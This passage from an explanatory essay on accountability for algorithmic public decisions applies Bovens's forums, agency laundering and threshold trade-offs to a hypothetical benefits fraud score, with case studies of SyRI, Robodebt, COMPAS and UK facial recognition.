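Bovens holds that a public organisation in a democracy faces at least five kinds of forum. Political forums include ministers, parliament and, at elections, the voters, to whom members of parliament answer. Bovens adds that the media increasingly act as a political forum, though they have no formal authority. Legal forums are the courts. Legal accountability is the least ambiguous kind because courts judge by detailed standards in statutes and precedents. Administrative forums include ombudsmen, audit offices, inspectors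 and other independent supervisors. Professional forums are the associations and disciplinary tribunals of occupations such as medicine and engineering. Social forums are interest groups, charities and associations of clients.

Each would ask the benefits agency something different about its fraud-risk score.

| Kind of forum | Example | What it would ask about the score | What it could do about a bad answer |
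|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Parliament, newspapers | Why does the agency score claimants at all, and does the fraud it finds justify investigating so many honest people? | Parliament can question the minister, change the law or press for a resignation; a newspaper can publish |
| Legal | The tribunal and the courts above it | Did the law allow the agency to suspend this claimant's payments on these grounds? | Annul the decision and order payment; a higher court may also strike down the rule |
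| Administrative | Ombudsman, audit office, data protection authority | Did the agency test the score, keep records and use no more personal data than it needed? | Publish criticism and recommend changes; some data protection authorities can also impose fines |
| Professional | A lawyers' or statisticians' association | Did the member who approved the score meet the profession's standards? | Reprimand or expel the member |
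| Social | A claimants' association, a charity | Whom does the score pick out, and what happens to them? | Protest, publicise the problem, or take it to a stronger forum |

Professional accountability is often missing in practice. A doctor who misreads a scan can lose her licence, but in most countries anyone may build a fraud score without belonging to a professional body. The agency's lawyers do belong to one, and they may have told the director that the suspension rule was lawful.

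Bovens is unsure whether client panels and interest groups count as forums, because many cannot pass judgement or impose sanctions. Researchers call accountability vertical when the forum has formal power over the actor, as a minister has over an agency, and horizontal when the actor answers only out of a sense of obligation. Accountability to an ombudsman who can criticise but not command falls between the two, and they call it diagonal.

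### The problem of many eyes

Because these forums apply different criteria, they can reach different verdicts on the same conduct. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. Suppose the agency considers lowering its cut-off from 70 to 60. Members of parliament who want to catch more fraud would approve. The ombudsman, who hears from people who wrongly lost their payments, would object. The audit office would want to know whether the extra investigations recover more than they cost. Each could be right by its own standard, but the agency can't satisfy them all. The political scientist Jonathan Koppell coined the term "multiple accountabilities disorder" for the trouble such conflicting expectations cause.

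Having many forums also gives the agency a way to avoid questions. It can answer the claimants' association by pointing to a favourable audit, although the auditors looked at costs, not at whether the suspension rule was fair. Forums can also neglect a question because each assumes that another has asked it. Several forums are still safer than one, because if parliament ignores a problem, a charity may take it to court.

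### Where the affected person stands

The table has no separate row for the claimant with the rent arrears, but Cooper and colleagues would add one. They combine Bovens's definition of accountability with Nissenbaum's account of blame, and conclude that the forum should include those who were harmed, or their representatives. In their view, anyone harmed through blameworthy action is almost always entitled to demand an explanation.

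This gives the claimant a right to question the agency herself, instead of hoping that a tribunal or an ombudsman asks what she wants to know. But she often cannot tell whether anyone acted wrongly until she has heard the explanation, so a strict reading of the condition would require her to prove the fault before she may ask about it. A workable rule would let her ask as soon as the decision has harmed her. She would still need someone else to impose consequences, since she can't annul the agency's decision.

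In *A relationship and not a thing*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue that accountability needs more than two parties. The developer or operator of a system is the actor, a regulator is the forum, and the public, including the people affected, is a third party to whom the forum must answer. Their model is the environmental impact assessment, where members of the public can go to court if they think the authorities accepted a poor assessment.

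Regulators often ask companies to carry out the required checks themselves. Metcalf and colleagues argue that a regulator's idea of an adequate check then moves towards what suits the companies. The regulator also relies on documents that the companies write, and a company that could be liable for dangers it knew about has an incentive not to look for them. If the public can challenge the regulator's judgement, the regulator has a reason to ask harder questions.

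The two proposals give claimants different rights. Under Cooper and colleagues' approach, the claimant can ask the agency why it suspended her payments. Under the scheme with three parties, she and others can also ask the data protection authority, as a group, why it approved the score. Asking as a group matters when the harm to each person is small. If the score slightly raises the chance of an investigation for everyone with two part-time jobs, a single claimant may be unable to show that it harmed her.

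Courts usually hear claims only from individuals who have been injured. Metcalf and colleagues, who concentrate on American law, give the example of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software matched him to a suspect. He could sue over his arrest, but the law gave people no way to challenge the biased data that such software may be trained on. The 2024 settlement of his case bars Detroit police from arresting people on a facial recognition match alone. An individual claim can therefore change a general rule, though here it did so only after a wrongful arrest.

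Adding the public also has drawbacks. Bovens requires a forum to be a particular body, and "the public" is not one. In practice it means whichever groups have the money and patience to litigate, and they may not share the claimant's priorities. The scheme also leaves open who supervises the courts. It works best for decisions about a whole system, while a right for the harmed person to ask questions suits decisions about her case, and an agency could owe answers to both her and the public.

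### Three stages at which a tool can defeat a forum

A forum may be entitled to an account and still not get one. Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, divides the process of giving an account into three stages (information, explanation and consequences) and argues that AI tools cause problems at each. She focuses on the common arrangement in which a tool advises a public official, who makes the decision.

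The forum needs information about what happened, but sometimes no record exists. Busuioc notes that many algorithms used in high-stakes public decisions, including decisions about benefits, leave no audit trail. Suppose the supplier updates its software in March and the tribunal hears the claimant's appeal in June. Unless somebody kept the old version and the inputs, nobody can reproduce her score of 78.

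In other cases the record exists but belongs to a company that refuses to disclose it. American freedom-of-information law lets the federal government cite trade secrecy to refuse requests about software from outside suppliers. Busuioc's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to offend again. Its maker does not publish the method, so journalists at ProPublica who suspected bias against black defendants had to compare defendants' scores with what those defendants later did.

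Disclosure doesn't help a forum that cannot understand what it receives. A model may combine thousands of features, and Busuioc doubts that a judge could assess the data and assumptions behind a risk score even with full access. Public bodies often buy such tools partly because they are short of staff and money, so they may understand the tools no better than the judge does.

At the explanation stage, the forum wants reasons. Developers sometimes add a second, simpler model that describes how the complicated one behaves. Busuioc warns that the simpler model is an approximation and may rely on different variables from the original. She prefers models that people can read directly, and cites research in which models with two or three features predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, which uses 137. That finding weakens the excuse that accuracy requires secrecy or complexity, but it concerns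 only one task, and simple models may do worse at others.

Explanation must also cover choices that look technical, such as which groups will bear more of a score's mistakes, and a forum that asks only how the software works will miss them. COMPAS's maker and its critics used different definitions of fairness, and researchers have shown that a score generally cannot satisfy both. Busuioc argues that the justice system should have settled this before courts started using the tool, but instead computer scientists argued about it afterwards.

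Consequences are less likely when information and explanation are weak, because people can't contest an error they can't see. Busuioc illustrates this with Eric Loomis, who was sentenced in Wisconsin to six years in prison and five of supervision after the judge referred to his COMPAS score. Neither Loomis nor the court knew how the tool calculated it. The state's supreme court held in 2016 that this did not violate his right to due process. Even a forum that fully understands a score may, like the ombudsman, lack the power to impose consequences.

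Most of these obstacles come from decisions by the organisation that buys the tool. It can refuse to sign a contract that keeps the method secret, and it can store its own records. Busuioc therefore places the duty to give reasons on public managers, who cannot outsource it. Legal rights to an explanation can help a forum demand answers, but they do not relieve the buyer of that duty.

### SyRI and the forums that questioned it

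The Dutch state described its welfare-fraud system SyRI (System Risk Indication) as a simple decision tree, yet outsiders struggled for years to find out what it did. The system combined government records to list people whom officials might investigate. It could use data on work, taxes, debts, education, health insurance and much else. Municipalities ran it between 2015 and 2019, and only in poor neighbourhoods with many people on benefits.

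Administrative forums asked the right questions about SyRI before it started. The Dutch data protection authority had already criticised two of its predecessors, one for failing to anonymise data and the other for having no legal basis. From 2012, the authority and the Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, examined the proposed rules for SyRI. They asked whether the intrusion was proportionate to the aim, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the rules specified clearly enough how officials could use the data. Both gave negative advice, but the government changed some details and left the main objections unanswered.

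Parliament had the power that these advisers lacked but did not use it. In 2014 both chambers passed the rules without debate as a "hammer piece", the Dutch term for an item that the chair approves with a tap of the gavel. Members later conceded that they had missed the rules' significance. They seem to have regarded SyRI as an administrative aid and so saw nothing political to discuss.

At the end of 2016 a social forum, a coalition of civil-society groups and individuals, reopened the matter by requesting documents about SyRI. The ministry released some but withheld the audit reports and privacy assessments, which the coalition needed to judge whether the system was proportionate. In March 2018 the coalition sued the state. Its claimants included two well-known writers, partly because television programmes would invite them to explain the case.

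The publicity led political forums to take up SyRI again. Members of parliament asked what it had achieved, and one asked repeatedly because she found the answers evasive. In Rotterdam, residents of two affected neighbourhoods protested, the city council debated the project, and the mayor cancelled it in July 2019. An evaluation from another municipality, Capelle aan den IJssel, had found that SyRI yielded nothing officials did not already know, and nobody had followed up its leads. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that the system had not detected a single case of fraud.

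On 5 February 2020 a Dutch court held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges said they could not check how the decision tree was created or what steps it contained, and that people on the list could not defend themselves against it. The state did not appeal.

The coalition had asked whether a government should profile poor neighbourhoods in this way at all, but it won on a narrower question, because the court could only test the legislation against the Convention. The court accepted that the state had a legitimate aim and should use new technology to fight fraud, but objected to the lack of safeguards. The ministry announced that it would not appeal and that it wanted to build a new system. It was for parliament to decide whether to have such a system, but parliament had passed up the chance to discuss it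 in 2014.

SyRI supports Busuioc's point about secrecy, but it was supposedly simple, which suggests that a forum can be denied an answer even when the algorithm is not difficult. It also shows how a weak forum can turn to a stronger one. The coalition could not compel the state to do anything, so it went to a court that could. This took more than three years from its first request for documents, and eight from the first official warnings.

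### Agency laundering

The Dutch state openly refused to release some documents, but an organisation can also prevent questions by letting people think it has nothing to explain. Rubel, Castro and Pham call this agency laundering in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*. They compare it to money laundering, in which a criminal mixes illegal cash with a lawful business's takings so that nobody asks where the cash came from.

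Their introductory example doesn't involve a computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject but fears the anger of the people who teach it. She hands the decision to a committee and fills it with colleagues she knows will abolish the subject. When people complain, she says the committee decided. That is true, but it leaves out her reasons and her part in producing the result.

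Rubel and colleagues apply the idea to schools in Houston, Texas. In 2012 the school district set out to dismiss its least effective teachers. It used EVAAS, a commercial product that estimates each teacher's contribution from pupils' yearly test results. In the first three years the district removed between 20% and 25% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Teachers could not check their scores, because the method was secret. The district also would not correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for everyone and might change other teachers' results.

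An agent launders its agency if it meets five conditions, and Rubel and colleagues find all five in Houston:

1. The agent is morally responsible for some area of activity. As an employer, the district was responsible for hiring, promoting and dismissing teachers.
2. The agent gives another process, person or body a causal part in that area. The district made EVAAS scores count in its decisions about dismissal.
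3. The agent credits that process with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability. The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of pupils' progress.
4. By doing these things, the agent obscures the extent of its own causal role. Talk of pupils' progress drew attention away from the district's choice to dismiss people over results that they only partly controlled. The American Statistical Association had warned in 2014 that teachers have a small effect on such scores and that rankings based on them are unstable.
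5. As a result, the agent fails to account adequately for what it is responsible for. The district told teachers that they were losing their jobs because they were ineffective, which the scores could not establish.

The fourth condition is the hardest to establish here. Every teacher knew that the district had adopted the scores and was dismissing teachers, but the district obscured why it was dismissing them by presenting a measure of pupils as if it were a measure of teachers. The teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal judge refused to dismiss their claim that they had no fair way to check the scores. Rubel and colleagues say the judge agreed that the district had violated the teachers' rights, which slightly overstates the ruling, because the parties settled before a trial.

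An organisation can meet the first three conditions without doing anything wrong. In a variation on the university example, the head of department expects any committee to abolish the subject, but sets one up because she believes the department should govern itself democratically. She has no hidden plan. She only needs to explain why she delegated the decision, and she can do so by giving that reason.

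Suppose the benefits agency's director sincerely believes the supplier's claim that the fraud score is accurate and neutral. When the claimant asks why she lost her payments, the director could tell her that the agency chose the software, set the cut-off at 70, knew that four in ten flagged claims would be honest, and decided to suspend payments anyway. The director could then defend each decision. Even if the defence were poor and the agency deserved criticism for it, the agency would not be laundering anything.

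The director might instead reply, just as sincerely, that an objective system selected the claim. All five conditions now seem to hold, although nobody meant to avoid a question. Rubel and colleagues allow that their definition is compatible with such inadvertent laundering and leave its moral importance open. "Laundering" is a harsh word for it because it suggests a plan. The fault is closer to negligence, since a director should know what her own agency decided. Her good faith affects how much she is to blame, but the claimant still has no account of who accepted the risk of suspending honest people, or why.

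Loomis's case shows a limit of the concept of agency laundering. Rubel and colleagues think the Wisconsin court avoided laundering, because it told judges that they may not rely on COMPAS alone and must support a sentence with independent reasons. Busuioc uses the same case as a warning, since the tool's method stayed secret. Both can be right, because the judge took responsibility for the sentence, but Loomis still could not test one of the things that may have influenced it. An official who takes responsibility for a decision has not laundered her agency, but a forum may also need to see how the tool produced its score.

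### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, and several forums had the power to question it from the start. Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, used the scheme to reclaim money from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held employers' figures for longer periods, often a whole year. The department's software divided the longer figure evenly into fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

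A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then stop working and claim benefits, correctly reporting no income. Averaging would spread her wages over 26 fortnights at A$500 each, so she would appear to have concealed A$500 in every fortnight she claimed benefits. The department would demand repayment unless she could produce payslips, sometimes from years before. According to SBS's *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*, the scheme wrongfully took A$721 million from around 400,000 people.

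A legal forum found the flaw as early as March 2017, when Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt and that the department had to prove one. He ruled the same way in other cases that year, but the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. The department could have appealed to a higher level, where decisions were public, but it did not, and it kept averaging other people's income. Carney's term ended in September 2017, and the government did not renew it.

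The tribunal could set aside the debt of anyone who appealed, but each ruling settled a single case, and most people never appealed. The department could lose every such case and keep the scheme. Similarly, when a claimant, Madeleine Masterton, sued in the Federal Court in 2019, the department wiped her debt and then argued that the judges had nothing left to decide.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an administrative forum, opened an investigation into the scheme in early 2017. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, had held internal legal advice since 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. The Ombudsman criticised how the scheme treated people but did not decide whether it was lawful, and the government then cited the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful,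 and officials left it as a draft.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt it had claimed from another woman, Deanna Amato, was unlawful, and it later agreed to refunds. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Cabinet had approved it in 2015 based on a proposal that did not mention that the law needed to change. Holmes found that officials had misled the Ombudsman and that the departments had failed to act on the tribunal's rulings. She recommended, among other things, that department heads be legally required to help the Ombudsman and that the tribunal's first-level decisions be published.

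The Royal Commission also referred six people, in a sealed section of its report, to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies them as five officials and Scott Morrison, the minister for social services when the scheme began and later prime minister. In June 2024 the NACC declined to investigate. The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024) reports that it declined because it thought an investigation was unlikely to find significant new evidence and would not add value in the public interest.

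Hundreds of people complained about the NACC's refusal to investigate to the official who oversees it. She found that the NACC's head, Paul Brereton, should have kept out of the decision entirely because he knew one of the six. The NACC had the decision reconsidered and opened an investigation in April 2025, without Brereton. This is close to what Metcalf and colleagues have in mind, since the forum, here the NACC, returned to the matter only because the public could hold it to account for refusing.

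On 11 March 2026 the NACC announced in a media release (NACC 2026) that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the 2015 proposal to Cabinet, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that the NACC attributed Morrison's failure to realise that the advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments, so he was excused by the kind of failings a minister is supposed to answer for.

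Neither Withnell nor Wilson will face trial as a result. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* explains that there was not enough admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, because a criminal court could not use key admissions from the investigation. The rule against using such admissions protects people whom the law compels to speak, but a forum may then have to choose between hearing the explanation and being able to punish. Both people have now answered by Bovens's definition, since he counts damage to a reputation as a consequence. Many of the people who had to repay invented debts would probably consider reputational damage too little.

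Others have faced discipline. In September 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct 97 times between them. It could penalise only those who still worked for the government.

Robodebt victims have had more success against the state than against individuals. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a class action. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that about 125,000 people will receive compensation and that the government plans to make the payments tax-free.

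*Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement* (Neilson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a staff member at Services Australia, the department's successor, alleged she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission. Forums depend on staff like her for much of what they know, and staff who expect retaliation are less likely to talk to the next inquiry.

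## For what: separating the acts that make up one decision

Australia's anti-corruption commission made two findings of corruption over Robodebt, each for a specific act of misleading other officials. It found nobody corrupt for running the scheme. A specific act is easier to judge than a whole scheme, because a forum can compare what the person did with a standard for that kind of act.

Deborah Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, gives the example of a bridge that collapses because one beam failed. The manufacturer may have made a flawed beam, the designers may have specified the wrong size, the contractor may have installed it badly, or the people in charge of the bridge may have allowed too much weight on it. In each case, a different party is accountable and is judged by a different standard. A designer who specified the correct size does not have to answer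 for bad installation.

### Seven acts behind one investigation

The investigation of the claimant with the rent arrears also depended on several acts by different people.

| Stage | Act | Who performs it | What that person has to justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone builds the system | Adopting the tool | The agency's director | Why the agency needs a score, and why a simpler check would not do |
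| Before anyone builds the system | Choosing what it predicts | The supplier's product manager | Why every repaid benefit counts as fraud, when some people repay honest overpayments |
| Design, building and testing | Supplying data | The tax authority, and the agency's developer who imports the records | Whether the records are accurate and suit this use |
| Design, building and testing | Setting the cut-off | The project team, or an engineer at the supplier | How many honest people the agency should investigate to catch one more fraud |
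| Use and afterwards | Relying on the score or overriding it | The caseworker | Whether she read the file as carefully as her time allowed, and what she concluded |
| Use and afterwards | Reviewing complaints | A complaints officer | Whether he looked at the evidence afresh or only confirmed that the score was above 70 |
| Use and afterwards | Correcting errors | The agency, the tax authority and the supplier | Whether they fixed the record, paid what they owed and looked for others with the same problem |

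The three stages come from Wieringa, who sorts questions about a system by when they arise. Before anyone builds the system, somebody should be able to say why the organisation needs it, which alternatives it considered and whom the system will affect. During design, building and testing, the questions are about how the system works, which data it learns from and how well it did in tests. Once the system is in use, somebody has to check that it still meets its original purpose and decide what to tell the people it affects. Wieringa warns that the stages overlap, since a team may have to return to its plan after a failed test.

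Buying a tool changes this order. The supplier had built the score before the agency asked whether it needed one, so the supplier had already chosen to count repaid benefits as fraud. The director accepted that choice when she bought the score, and she should be able to explain why.

The same act can be judged by different standards, so *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) treats "for what?" and "by which standards?" as separate questions. A manager could judge the caseworker's reliance on the score by how many investigations she opens or by how carefully she reads the files, and the caseworker may do well by one standard but badly by the other.

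It can also be unclear whether someone's act made any difference. Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*, draw three causal diagrams of the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. In the first, the safety driver can steer the car herself. In the second, she can affect the car only through the software. In the third, she has no influence, so she is no longer among those accountable. The mathematics does not settle which diagram is right, so people have to argue about the assumptions. At the benefits agency, they would argue about whether a caseworker can close a flagged claim in practice. If managers reverse every such closure, her decision to rely on the score hardly counts as a separate act.

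A British audit judged the separate acts of one benefit scheme differently. In June 2026 the National Audit Office reported on an attempt by the tax authority, HMRC, to stop child benefit for families who had left the country. Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not ‘adequately consider’ impact* (2026) reports that 23,000 families wrongly lost the benefit because data falsely showed they had emigrated. HMRC was short of experienced staff and had removed a check against payroll records, which could have shown that a parent still worked in Britain. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) reports that the auditors still thought HMRC was right to look for new methods. HMRC could defend its search for a new method and still have to answer for removing the check.

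### The price of a cut-off

Suppose the benefits agency receives 10,000 claims a month, of which 200 are fraudulent, and caseworkers investigate every claim the software flags. The project team compares a cut-off of 70 with one of 80.

| | Cut-off A (70) | Cut-off B (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 160 of 200 | 100 of 200 |
| Honest claims flagged | 490 of 9,800 | 196 of 9,800 |
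| Total flagged | 650 | 296 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 25% | About 34% |

The supplier told the agency that four in ten flagged claims would be honest, but at a cut-off of 70, three in four are honest. Both figures can be correct. If about 9% of the supplier's test claims were fraudulent, software that catches 80% of frauds and flags 5% of honest claims would produce the supplier's figure. Only 2% of the agency's claims are fraudulent, so the same software flags far more honest claims for each fraud it finds.

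Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 catches 60 more frauds and puts 294 more honest people under investigation, or 4.9 for each extra fraud. Only 60 of the 354 extra flags, or 17%, are correct, compared with 25% overall. The claimant scored 78, so she is one of the 294.

Whether 4.9 is too many depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) gives a standard way to relate that number to the severity of the mistakes, in a study of whether to offer a donated kidney in the normal order of the waiting list or outside it. Applied to fraud, the method assigns a loss of 1 to a wrongful investigation and a loss of β to a missed fraud. If a claim has probability p of being fraudulent, the expected loss is 1 − p from investigating it and βp from leaving it alone. Investigating has the lower expected loss when p is greater than 1/(1 + β).

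If β is 4.9, the formula gives 17%, the share of fraud among the extra claims. Preferring 70 to 80 therefore makes sense only if missing a fraud is at least 4.9 times as bad as investigating an honest person. Somebody has to choose the value of β, since neither the formula nor the data determines it. The kidney study reports results for seven values between 0.1 and 9.

Medical researchers make this trade-off explicit. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), a guide to testing such models, discusses a model that estimates whether a tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between a more and a less extensive operation. The guide explains that a surgeon who chooses the bigger operation whenever the risk of malignancy is 5% or more accepts up to 19 unnecessary ones for each necessary one. With a threshold of 40%, the surgeon accepts up to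 three unnecessary ones for every two necessary ones. The guide concludes that medical rather than statistical arguments should determine the threshold. For the agency, the corresponding arguments are about what fraud costs the public and what a suspended payment does to a household.

The project team might try to settle the matter by comparing savings with costs. Suppose each extra fraud caught saves £2,000 and each investigation costs £150 in staff time. The lower cut-off then saves £120,000 a month and costs £53,100, a gain of £66,900, or about £228 for each additional honest person investigated. The calculation is useful, but it assigns no cost to what happens to those people, which is also a value judgement.

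The team might say instead that it made no such judgement, and chose 70 because the agency had enough staff for 650 investigations a month. Staffing limits how many investigations the agency can do, but the agency did not have to spend every available hour on them, and caseworkers could have spent longer on fewer files.

### Who chose the number

The project team may never have discussed this. Studies in Wieringa's review found that specifications often omit how to balance the two kinds of error, which leaves developers to notice and raise the issue. If the software came with a default of 70 and nobody at the agency changed it, an engineer at the supplier decided how many honest claimants the agency would investigate, perhaps without knowing that the agency suspends payments.

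The caseworker's reasons for one flag don't explain this choice. She can say that the claimant scored 78, that the cut-off was 70 and that the wage records disagreed with the claim. Her manager could ask about all 650 files, get a good answer each time, and still not learn why the agency prefers 650 investigations to 296. To see the trade-off, somebody has to compare the two groups of claims, and the caseworker did not choose between them. Whether she takes on some responsibility for the trade-off by relying on the score is a further moral question.

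British police chiefs have made a choice of this kind openly among themselves. Police use software to compare pictures of unknown people with about 19 million custody photographs. According to the government's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*, the Home Office bought the algorithm, and officers must check every match by eye and look for other evidence before acting on it. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that in September 2024 police chiefs learned that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. Their national council ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order the next month after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold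 had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%, according to Techdirt's *UK Law Enforcement Pushed Hard To Maintain Access*.

An officer who checks each match carefully has met her responsibility for the checking. She cannot explain why some groups should face more false suggestions than others, but the police chiefs can, because they considered the alternative and rejected it. The fall from 56% to 14% does not show whether they were right, because the figures include all possible matches, whether correct or mistaken.

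Organisations also adopt thresholds from tests of other products. Essex Police planned to set the threshold for live facial recognition, which scans passers-by, at 0.6 or above so that false alarms would be spread fairly between groups. According to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial*, the campaign group Big Brother Watch objected that the figure came from tests of another company's software. London's Metropolitan Police use the software from those tests, and POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of their 2,077 alerts at 0.6 in 2024–25 were correct. But 0.6 on a different product's scale may produce many more false alerts.

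A politician asking about choices like these has to name the right act. In October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what proportion of those referrals it had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. According to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied that it does not use such models to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. It gave none of the figures. The invented agency could truthfully give the same reply, because its caseworker makes every referral. A question about how staff choose which claims to look at would be harder to avoid.

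A drawback of separating the acts is that every contributor may have a reasonable defence even when the combination is harmful. The project team could defend a cut-off of 70 if an investigation meant a telephone call. The lawyers could defend suspending payments if investigations were rare and usually right. Together, these two choices stop payments to 490 honest people a month. Wieringa allows for both a modular account of one aspect of a system and an integral account of all of it. The agency needs both, and the director is the natural person to give the integral one because she could see the cut-off and the suspension rule together.

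### Answering for an outcome or for a process

A person can answer for the outcome of her conduct or for how she went about it. Under an outcome standard, the caseworker would have to explain why an investigation found no fraud, while under a process standard she would have to show that she read the file, considered the claimant's side and recorded her reasons.

The process standard is the only fair one for the caseworker. At a cut-off of 70, three in four of her investigations will concern honest people even if she does everything the agency asks, so judging her by results would punish her for a cut-off somebody else chose. She may also be unlucky, because one month's files can contain less fraud than another's.

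The director is in a different position because luck largely evens out over thousands of claims, and she can find out the error rates in advance and has the power to change them. If half of her agency's investigations of honest people lead to rent arrears, she needs a better answer than that the project team followed its process. An outcome standard is fair when the actor could foresee the results and had enough control to change them.

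The forum also needs to be able to measure the outcome. The agency will not discover the 40 frauds below the cut-off unless it investigates a random sample of unflagged claims. If the minister rewards the director for the share of flags that are right, she can raise that share from 25% to 34% by moving the cut-off to 80, and nobody will notice the 60 additional frauds that escape. Rewarding her for the number of frauds caught instead gives her a reason to lower the cut-off and investigate more honest people. A fair outcome standard has to count both missed frauds and investigations of honest people.

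A process standard has its own weakness, since staff can complete every step of a bad procedure. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) conclude in *Justifiability and AI* that whether one should justify a process or its results depends on the context. They suggest that drawing lots might be a justifiable way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, but not to choose who receives a kidney in ordinary circumstances, however neutral the draw.

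They also describe a hospital that treats the sickest patients first and discovers that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. If it then switches to treating the poorest first, the overall numbers may look balanced, but the hospital would still have to explain why it changed the rule halfway through.

The claimant, by contrast, wants a remedy. The agency adopted a system it could expect to flag hundreds of honest people a month, and it keeps the savings from the frauds it catches. It is therefore fair for the agency to answer to her for the outcome by restoring her payments and covering the cost of the arrears, even if every employee followed a sound process. Whether an employee deserves discipline depends on the process that employee followed.

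Forums can ask about process before anything has gone wrong. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide for organisations that build AI systems, calls this anticipatory accountability and treats remedial accountability, which comes after the event, as a necessary fallback. The guide recommends keeping records throughout a project. If the team had had to write down before the launch why it chose 70, it would at least have noticed that it was making a choice.

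### What an adequate account contains

For Johnson, accountability is a social practice that depends on shared norms, and this practice is still developing for algorithms. A bridge engineer who has to justify a beam's design can point to accepted methods of calculation, but Johnson argues that people who design and use algorithms mostly lack such norms. Nobody has settled how they should choose data, when a model is accurate enough, or what counts as an adequate explanation and for whom.

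Johnson's account differs from Bovens's on what happens when the actor denies owing an explanation. Suppose no law requires a factory to tell residents what it releases into their water, and it refuses to tell them. She thinks it would be wrong to say simply that the factory is not accountable, because demands like the residents' help to create the obligation. Even a company that evades complaints about pollution by reporting on its charitable work can strengthen the expectation that it should report to the public.

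This explains why the claimant may find that nobody can tell her who chose 70, and why the question is still worth asking, but it does not give her an answer now. While the agency can ignore her without consequence, it is more accurate to say that it *ought* to be accountable to her than that it is. Norms are also more developed in some fields than in others, as the medical guidance on thresholds shows.

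Many proposals try to fill this gap with transparency. Williams and colleagues argue that answerability must come first, because a duty to be transparent has little effect unless somebody can hold an organisation to account for breaching it. They also distinguish information an organisation volunteers from information people seek in order to challenge something. The agency could publish the software's entire source code and still not give the claimant what she needs: the wage figures it used, the cut-off, and the name of an office that has to defend both.

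An explanation is also different from a justification. Babic and colleagues give the example of a man who donates blood to get a free test for an infection he thinks he has. His reason explains the donation but does not justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting other patients at risk. Philosophers call the reason that moved him a motivating reason, and a reason that counts in favour of an act a normative reason.

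Software that "explains" a complex model often supplies neither an explanation nor a justification. Busuioc's warning about simplified models applies to LIME, a common method that fits a separate formula to each person's case. LIME may indicate that a rejected loan applicant's debts weighed most heavily, but the formula can differ for the next applicant. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) adds that knowing which inputs influenced a prediction does not establish whether the prediction is defensible by any explicit standard. Even a perfect explanation would not establish this. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, fully transparent rule for allocating organs that nobody could justify, because it lowers a patient's chances if he drives a red sports car.

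They conclude that people affected by automated decisions need a right to a justification rather than to an explanation, and that a reliable, justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody understands it. They compare this to an appeal court, which reviews the reasons a trial judge gave and does not try to discover what actually led her to the decision.

This works well for the cut-off, where the claimant wants to know why 4.9 honest people per fraud is acceptable and doesn't much need to know how the software works. It works less well for her own score. The agency might justify the cut-off and never notice that the tax authority had counted one month's wages twice. Somebody would find that error only by tracing how the score came to be 78. Motives sometimes matter too. Babic and colleagues accept that an appeal court would want to know if the judge had taken a bribe, and a tribunal would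 want to know if a caseworker had picked a claim because of the claimant's surname.

### When an explanation moves the blame

An explanation can make accountability worse if it draws attention to the wrong party. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that this can happen when a system produces explanations after its decisions. People blame others partly for their reasons, so a system that appears to give reasons may itself seem blameworthy, which draws attention away from its designers.

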